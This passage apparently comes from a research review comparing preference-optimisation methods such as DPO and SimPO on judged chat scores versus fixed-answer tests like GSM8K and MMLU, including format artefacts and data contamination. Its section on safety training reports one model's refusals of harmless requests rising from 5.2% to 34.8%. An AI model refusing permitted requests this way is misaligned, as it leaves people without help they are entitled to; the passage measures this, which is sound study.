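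Feuer and colleagues also trained the UltraChat model with four other preference methods. The methods with higher Arena-Hard scores tended to have lower knowledge scores. IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score (15.7) and the lowest knowledge score (21.3), while ORPO scored 11.5 on Arena-Hard and 23.6 on knowledge.

The paper's abstract claims more broadly that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction-following. Part of the evidence is a comparison of eight leading models, in which Arena-Hard scores had correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 with results on two collections of fixed-answer tests. With only eight models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be strong or absent. The before-and-after results are more convincing because they compare each model with its own starting point.

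### SimPO's gains on chat and losses in mathematics

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) published both kinds of score for their own method and its rivals. They trained two SFT models on UltraFeedback's responses. For the already instruction-tuned models, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but sampled new responses from the model itself. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

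| Starting model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 8.4 | 60.1 | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| with DPO | 15.1 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 21.8 |
| with SimPO | 21.5 | 59.2 | 50.7 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 6.2 | 64.9 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| with DPO | 18.2 | 64.3 | 53.5 | 38.7 |
| with SimPO | 22.0 | 64.0 | 59.5 | 31.5 |
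| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 67.1 | 51.7 | 68.7 |
| with DPO | 40.3 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 49.8 |
| with SimPO | 44.7 | 65.6 | 60.7 | 50.7 |

MMLU scores fell by less than two points in every case. The GSM8K losses were far larger, and after DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct solved about 250 fewer of the 1,319 problems. But DPO barely changed Mistral 7B Instruct's GSM8K score, which went from 40.5% to 40.3%.

TruthfulQA scores rose by 7 to 14 points for the models in the table, which surprised Meng and colleagues. One possible reason is that the original UltraFeedback dataset contains every TruthfulQA question. Unless the team removed them, the models trained on the test questions, and the gain is weak evidence that they became more truthful in general.

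After users complained that the released Llama 3 model had become worse at other tasks, Meng and colleagues repeated the training at lower learning rates. This time they tested mathematics and knowledge without worked examples in the prompt.

| SimPO learning rate, Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
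| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Halving the learning rate kept two-thirds of the AlpacaEval gain and avoided nearly all of the loss. A team that chose its settings by AlpacaEval alone would pick those in the last row and would not see the loss.

Meng and colleagues suggest one way that preference training could make a model worse at mathematics. A right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", so lowering the probability of the wrong solution can also lower the probability of steps that the right one needs. An SFT term counteracts this by directly raising the probability of the preferred response. When the team added one to SimPO, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. The lower learning rate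 looks like the better remedy, although the two remedies were tested with different GSM8K prompts.

### Lost ability or a different answer format

Some losses come from how the scoring program reads answers. On GSM8K, it may look for a number after a particular marker and miss correct answers written any other way. In an extreme example from Li, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% when the program accepted other formats. SimPO seemed to lower the strict score to 6.9%, but a test that misses most of the correct answers can't show whether the model got worse at mathematics.

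*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) proposes leaving difficult examples out of DPO training. It attributes a drop in Mistral 7B's GSM8K score partly to the required format. The drop shrank when the training data included 10% more of the difficult examples, so format was probably not the only cause.

The released SimPO model's loss on GSM8K also seems to be real, because it appears both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 55.7% with five examples and from 78.5% to 57.4% with none. On MMLU, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points with examples but by 6.8 without. The MMLU version with examples usually compares the probabilities of the answer letters, whereas the version without them has the model write out its answer. The model may therefore have kept its knowledge but become worse at reasoning its way to an answer or stating it.

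Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, separated the two kinds of loss more carefully. The "alignment tax" is the ability a model loses when it is trained to be more helpful or safer. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token and adds an SFT term. The training pairs were about company filings. In most pairs, the preferred answer was about 200 words long, and the rejected one was shorter and lacked figures and dates.

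Partway through training, accuracy at extracting details from filings was 61.6% under exact matching but 98.8% when the scorer treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer, so the apparent collapse was a change in format. By the end of training, extraction accuracy was only 0.6 points lower than at the start, and accuracy in writing structured tool calls was 3.5 points lower. On a third task, which asked for one of five short labels, accuracy fell by 30 points. Format errors spiked during training and then became rarer, but content errors kept increasing, so a more lenient scorer wouldn't have removed this loss. The preference data contained no examples of the label task, and its long preferred answers may have made short labels harder to produce. These results come from one small model trained on artificial preference data, and Yuan did not test what happens without the SFT term.

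### Other data, other results

Papers report very different GSM8K scores for DPO on the same models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues reported 49.8% after DPO, while *FocalPO* (2025) reports 75.4%. For Mistral 7B, the figures are 21.8% and 31.8%. The papers may have used different prompts and settings, but the gaps are too large for any single figure to describe DPO's effect on mathematical performance.

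The table shows DPO results from *Fixing It in Post* (2025) for Llama 3.1 8B and from *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) for OLMo 2 1B. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Model and SFT data | Preference data | MMLU (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu | Tulu | 62.9 → 62.1 | 12.3 → 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SmolTalk | Tulu | 62.9 → 63.3 | 10.4 → 12.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Tulu | 40.6 → 41.8 | 3.5 → 4.6 |
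| OLMo 2 1B | UltraFeedback | 40.6 → 41.2 | 3.5 → 4.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | CodePref | 40.6 → 40.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |

The first two rows show two versions of the same model trained on the same preference data, yet MATH rose by 8.5 points for one and 2.2 for the other. The effect of DPO therefore depends on the SFT stage as well as the preference data. GSM8K fell slightly for the first model even as MATH rose, so the same training can raise one mathematics score and lower another.

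Training on mathematics doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), ordinary DPO changed the GSM8K scores of four models by −7.0, −16.2, +0.9 and −61.0 points. Step-DPO, which compares single steps instead of whole solutions, raised them by 0.1 to 1.9 points. This fits the idea that making a whole wrong solution less likely also makes its correct steps less likely, although a loss of 61 points suggests the model had largely stopped producing usable answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned methods, by contrast, all improved when trained on mathematics pairs.

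Preference optimisation may harm larger models less. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained models on instructions with several requirements, then tested them on mathematics, coding and general chat. DPO lowered GSM8K scores, but the losses tended to be smaller for larger models, and the 70-billion-parameter models improved on some tasks. The paper's own method, which ensures that the preferred response meets every requirement, beat DPO by 4.6 and 2.5 points on two instruction-following tests.

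Recent results are also milder than Meng and colleagues' worst cases. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports no consistent loss compared with SFT for its variant of DPO on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and no fall in GSM8K scores. In Li's experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every method's average score on three general reasoning tests stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's. Li trained only on GSM8K problems, though, so this doesn't show that training on chat data is equally harmless.

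### Safer answers and needless refusals

UltraFeedback mainly rewards helpfulness, so there is little reason to expect large safety gains from it. *SafeEvo* (2026) trained three models with DPO on safety data. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 52.9% to 12.7% on the first model, from 7.5% to 0.2% on the second and from 30.0% to 5.6% on the third. GSM8K scores fell by less than a point on the first model and rose on the other two, and MMLU scores barely changed.

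The training also increased needless refusals on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. The rate rose from 5.2% to 34.8% on the second model, but by only two and four points on the other two. The second model had rarely answered AdvBench's requests even before training, but its rate of unsafe answers on another safety test fell from 34.0% to zero, so the training made it much safer but considerably less helpful.

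### The case for judged helpfulness

*FocalPO* found lower MMLU and GSM8K scores after preference training but argues that such tests are largely irrelevant, because alignment aims to make answers helpful, truthful and consistent with what the user wants. This is a reasonable defence of gains in helpfulness but a less convincing one for truthfulness, since a model that gets more facts wrong gives less truthful answers, even without any intent to mislead.

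Many useful qualities of a reply can't be marked against an answer key. Meng and colleagues compare two replies to a question about how to tell whether someone is genuinely interested in a conversation. The DPO model gives one long list of signs, while the SimPO model groups them under headings, which makes them easier to follow but would not raise a score on a mathematics test.

In their next example, two SimPO models answer a question about what language Argentines speak. One gives a single sentence, and the other adds a formatted list about local vocabulary and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues prefer the second answer for its detail and layout, but it contains an error. It claims that Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" as "sh", a sound they actually use for "ll" and "y". A judge that favours detail could easily reward this answer despite the mistake.

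The strongest evidence that gains measured by a model judge can be real comes from Gemma 2 9B. SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, from 51.1% to 72.4%, with little change in mathematics (GSM8K went from 87.4% to 88.0%) or knowledge (MMLU went from 72.7% to 72.2%). DPO had similar results, with a win rate of 67.8% and no loss in mathematics. The SimPO model also rose from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, so the improvement was clearly not limited to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, although those voters have style preferences of their own.

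*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains on both kinds of test. Its method, which has no β or margin to tune, beat earlier ones by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and had the best average rank on ten fixed-answer tests. The ranking compares preference methods only with one another, so a method could come first even if it lowered the model's scores, as long as the others lowered them more.

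Judges have also become better at spotting errors since Feuer and colleagues' experiment. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of the labels in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and with 84.9% of the human preferences in MT-Bench, excluding ties in both cases. A current judge would probably penalise a changed fact more heavily than GPT-4o-mini did. But that doesn't help to interpret older scores, including those from the many comparisons between pairwise and listwise training that used GPT-4 Turbo or a small model as the judge.

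### Listwise methods on checkable tasks

Few experiments compare listwise and pairwise training on tests with fixed answers. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) makes the most direct comparison. Its method, λ-DPO, trains the policy to match a target distribution over all the responses to a prompt. The table gives results for two of the paper's models.

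| Test | First model, DPO (%) | First model, λ-DPO (%) | Second model, DPO (%) | Second model, λ-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.5 | 48.7 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 40.4 | 45.6 | 32.7 | 38.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 26.1 | 29.0 | 15.9 | 18.1 |
| MathQA | 30.9 | 32.8 | 23.4 | 29.4 |
| Average of six tests | 43.7 | 46.2 | 36.8 | 40.0 |

λ-DPO leads on every test, which is encouraging for listwise training. But the paper's comparison covers only λ-DPO, DPO and SimPO, without the starting models. λ-DPO may have improved their knowledge and reasoning, or it may simply have done less damage than DPO. It also learns from more responses and from ratings of several qualities, so the gain could come from the data. Nor is it clear that DPO had equally well-chosen settings, and Meng and colleagues' learning-rate experiment shows how much settings can affect exactly these tests.

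In reinforcement learning, POLPO's listwise loss outperformed DPO on short Python problems but was barely better at following instructions. Human comparisons are just as scarce, and LiPO's raters clearly preferred its listwise loss only for the small model. None of these experiments is known to have given both kinds of loss the same number of responses and tuned their settings equally thoroughly.
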